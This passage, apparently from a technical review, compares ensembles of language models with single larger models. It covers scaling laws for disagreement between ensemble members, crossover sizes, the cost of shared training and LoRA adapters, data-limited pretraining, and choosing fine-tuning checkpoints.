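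These shares depend on how much loss is unavoidable, which nobody knows exactly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate it at 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte of text. If it were below about 0.14, the recovered share would shrink with size in all the public model families. The law for the spread does not depend on this estimate.

Kirsch agrees with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that disagreement shrinks as models grow, but draws a nearly opposite conclusion. Kirsch worries that large models' disagreement understates what they don't know. That concern is reasonable for the digit networks, whose accuracy stayed level as disagreement fell. In the language models, error fell faster than disagreement, so disagreement became a better guide to error, though it still captured only a small part of it.

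The results of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues are also in tension with those of Abe and colleagues, who found that disagreement added little to the members' own uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh's group estimated the avoidable loss at individual points in the text by treating a stronger model's predictions as correct. For the largest models tested in four public families, spread explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this loss. The entropy of a single model's prediction, which measures how evenly it distributes probability, explained 10% to 27%. A likely reason for the difference is that a photograph usually has one correct label, so a classifier's uncertainty mostly reflects what it hasn't learned, whereas a language model can be uncertain about the next word just because many words would fit. Abe's group also had a different aim. They tested whether disagreement identifies shifted data, while Ravanbakhsh's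 group tested whether it identifies places where a model could do better.

### Two models or one twice the size

Suppose a developer can train either S models with N weights each or one model with S × N weights, all on the same text. The two options take about the same compute, both in training and in use. If a single model's avoidable loss contains a term aN^−α, the options reduce log loss by

- a × (1 − S^−α) × N^−α for the larger model
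- c × (1 − 1/S) × N^−γ for the ensemble

where a and c are constants that researchers fit to measured losses. Both gains shrink as N grows, but the gain from averaging shrinks more slowly because γ is smaller than α. If the two laws continue to hold, the ensemble must therefore win above some size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove this and derive the size at which it happens. They also prove that a crossover exists when the larger model gets more training text and only total training compute is equal, though it comes at a larger size.

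The crossover can be very far away. If α = 0.3, γ = 0.2, and doubling a model of one billion weights gains twice as much as averaging two, the two gains become equal only when N is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as large, because their ratio changes in proportion to N^0.1. Small changes in the exponents also move the crossover a long way. For Pythia, another family of language models, the estimated crossover for pairs ranges from 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion weights per member. For DataDecide, a third family, it ranges from 20 billion to 750 billion at equal training compute. Both ranges reflect only the uncertainty about unavoidable loss, so the true uncertainty is larger.

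Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured did worse than the larger model. For example, nine Pythia models with 162 million weights each had a joint loss of 0.627 nats per byte, while a single Pythia with 405 million weights, trained on the same amount of text, had an average loss of 0.588. The nine smaller models together also take about 3.6 times as much compute to run.

One pair of DataDecide models, with 371 million weights each, had a joint loss of 0.559, lower than the 0.565 of a single model with 759 million weights trained on the same amount of text. But a model with 598 million weights, trained on more text with the same total training compute as the pair, tied with the pair and took less compute to run. None of these comparisons used fully optimised models, since the researchers took published checkpoints at different stages of their learning-rate schedules.

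Ensembles did better on specialised text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the comparisons on chess games, folk tunes in musical notation, chemical formulas written as strings, and computer-checked mathematics. The spread was often several times as large as on web text, and many ensembles beat a single model with the same budget.

An ensemble that loses to a larger model on web text but beats it on chess games does better under shift than its performance on web text would predict. This is evidence against the claim that ensembles have no effective robustness. But the models may have seen similar material in pretraining, and the result concerns log loss on a few unusual formats. Abe and colleagues tested a milder shift, using photographs in familiar categories.

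### The price of shared training

Those ensembles had members with separate pretraining runs, while fine-tuned ensembles usually share one. To measure the cost of sharing, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models that read text one character at a time. They copied a model partway through training and let the copy continue on the remaining text in a different order. If the members share the first b of T units of training, and R is the spread they retain compared with independently trained models, then

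1 − R ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

A copy made halfway through training (b/T = 0.5) loses 0.857 × 0.5^0.445, or about 63%, of the spread, while the pair takes a quarter less compute to train. A copy made after a tenth of training loses about 31%.

Members fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint have nearly all their training in common, but the formula can't predict how much spread they keep. At b/T = 1 the members would be identical and lose 100% of their spread, but the formula gives 86%. Fine-tuning also introduces new data and a new task. Reward models with a shared checkpoint still achieved 40% to 70% of the gain from separate pretraining seeds, though that gain was measured in win rates, not spread.

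LoRA adapters reduced the spread further. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues froze a model after five eighths of its training and trained two adapters on the remaining text. The adapters' spread was two to four times smaller than that of models that continued training with all their weights. The averaged adapters also had a higher loss than one model that continued training in the ordinary way.

This conflicts with the experiment in which LoRA members disagreed more than fully fine-tuned ones about skin images. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that the earlier experiment used a different baseline, whose members shared a checkpoint. But they also compared adapters with fully trained copies of the same checkpoint, and the adapters still differed less from one another. The difference in tasks is a more likely explanation. Their adapters continued the original training on the same kind of text, so they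 had little new to learn, while the image adapters had to learn to classify skin lesions.

They also tried to restore the lost spread by rewarding one member for disagreeing with the other. The table gives losses in bits per byte for a model with 2.8 million weights, again copied after five eighths of training:

| | Average member's loss | Spread | Ensemble's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
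| Shared training, reward for disagreement | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent training | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The reward nearly tripled the spread, but the average member's loss rose by almost as much, so the ensemble hardly improved. Across four model sizes, the higher loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the added spread. With ordinary averaging of probabilities, the reward made the ensemble worse at every size. The image ensembles that moved too far from their checkpoint failed in the same way, since their members disagreed more but were less accurate.

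### When training text is scarce

Making a model larger can't improve it indefinitely if the training text is limited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied an extreme case, with unlimited training compute but only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, larger models and more passes through the text eventually increased the loss. Weight decay up to 30 times as strong as usual prevented this, and the loss then fell steadily as model size increased.

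To compare the best possible results, they fitted a curve to the measured losses and estimated the limit that each approach would reach. The losses are in nats per token, so they are not comparable with those per byte:

| | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| One ever-larger model, strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more models with 300 million weights each | 3.34 |
| The same, with training settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
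| Ever more and ever-larger models | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three models with 300 million weights each beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The members must be large enough, however, since even an unlimited number of models with 150 million weights each would not have reached 3.43.

The ensemble did best when each member trained for more passes through the text, and with weaker weight decay, than was best for a single model. Members that overfit somewhat formed a better ensemble even though each was worse alone, much like the adapters that Wang and colleagues trained for 20 passes. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the text gave most of the benefit of changing both.

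These results seem to contradict the claim by Abe and colleagues that a better single model can replace an ensemble. But Kim and colleagues also trained such a model. They generated text with an ensemble of eight models, then trained a new model with 300 million weights on both this text and the original text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best ordinary model of that size and 3.32 for the ensemble. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, but the researchers had to train the other eight models first.

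The contrast with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues comes mainly from the amount of training text. With 200 million tokens, extra size soon stops helping, while separately trained models still learn somewhat different things from the same text. The Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, 1,500 times as many, so a larger model still had plenty to learn.

Kim and colleagues also built ensembles from a shared checkpoint. They trained copies of Llama 3.2, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, for several passes through 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. On three mathematics tests, one copy averaged 35.8%, two together 38.8%, four 40.4% and eight 40.6%. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings scored 39.2%. Ensemble members that start from the same checkpoint can therefore differ enough to help a lot when data are limited. The experiment did not include a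 larger model trained on the same 4 billion tokens.

### Larger checkpoints for fine-tuning

None of these studies compared an ensemble of fine-tuned classifiers with a larger fine-tuned model. Abe and colleagues trained image networks from scratch. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured next-token prediction, and a small improvement in that loss does not necessarily change any answer on a classification task.

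Fine-tuning resembles the setting of Kim and colleagues in one way, since labelled examples are usually scarce. But a larger pretrained model also brings knowledge from its own pretraining, which the larger models in their experiment could not do. If someone has already published the checkpoint, the developer doesn't have to pay for that pretraining.

On all three datasets tested by Samplawski and colleagues, one adapter on the larger Qwen3 model had better accuracy, ECE and log loss than an ensemble of ten on the smaller model. It was 9 to 16 points more accurate and used less than a third of the compute per answer. This rough comparison doesn't show which would do better under distribution shift, because the test questions resembled the training data.

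The reward-model comparison is closer to a test under distribution shift. It compares one model with 3 billion weights to ensembles of five models with 770 million weights each, which take slightly more compute to run. In best-of-n selection, the larger model's win rate on summaries was four points higher than that of an ensemble fine-tuned from one pretrained checkpoint, and the two were about equal on dialogue. An ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds matched the larger model on summaries and beat it by about one point on dialogue.

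A developer with a small fine-tuned model should therefore probably try a larger checkpoint before building an ensemble. A developer who already uses the largest available model doesn't have that option, and at that size an ensemble should also remove the largest share of the avoidable loss.
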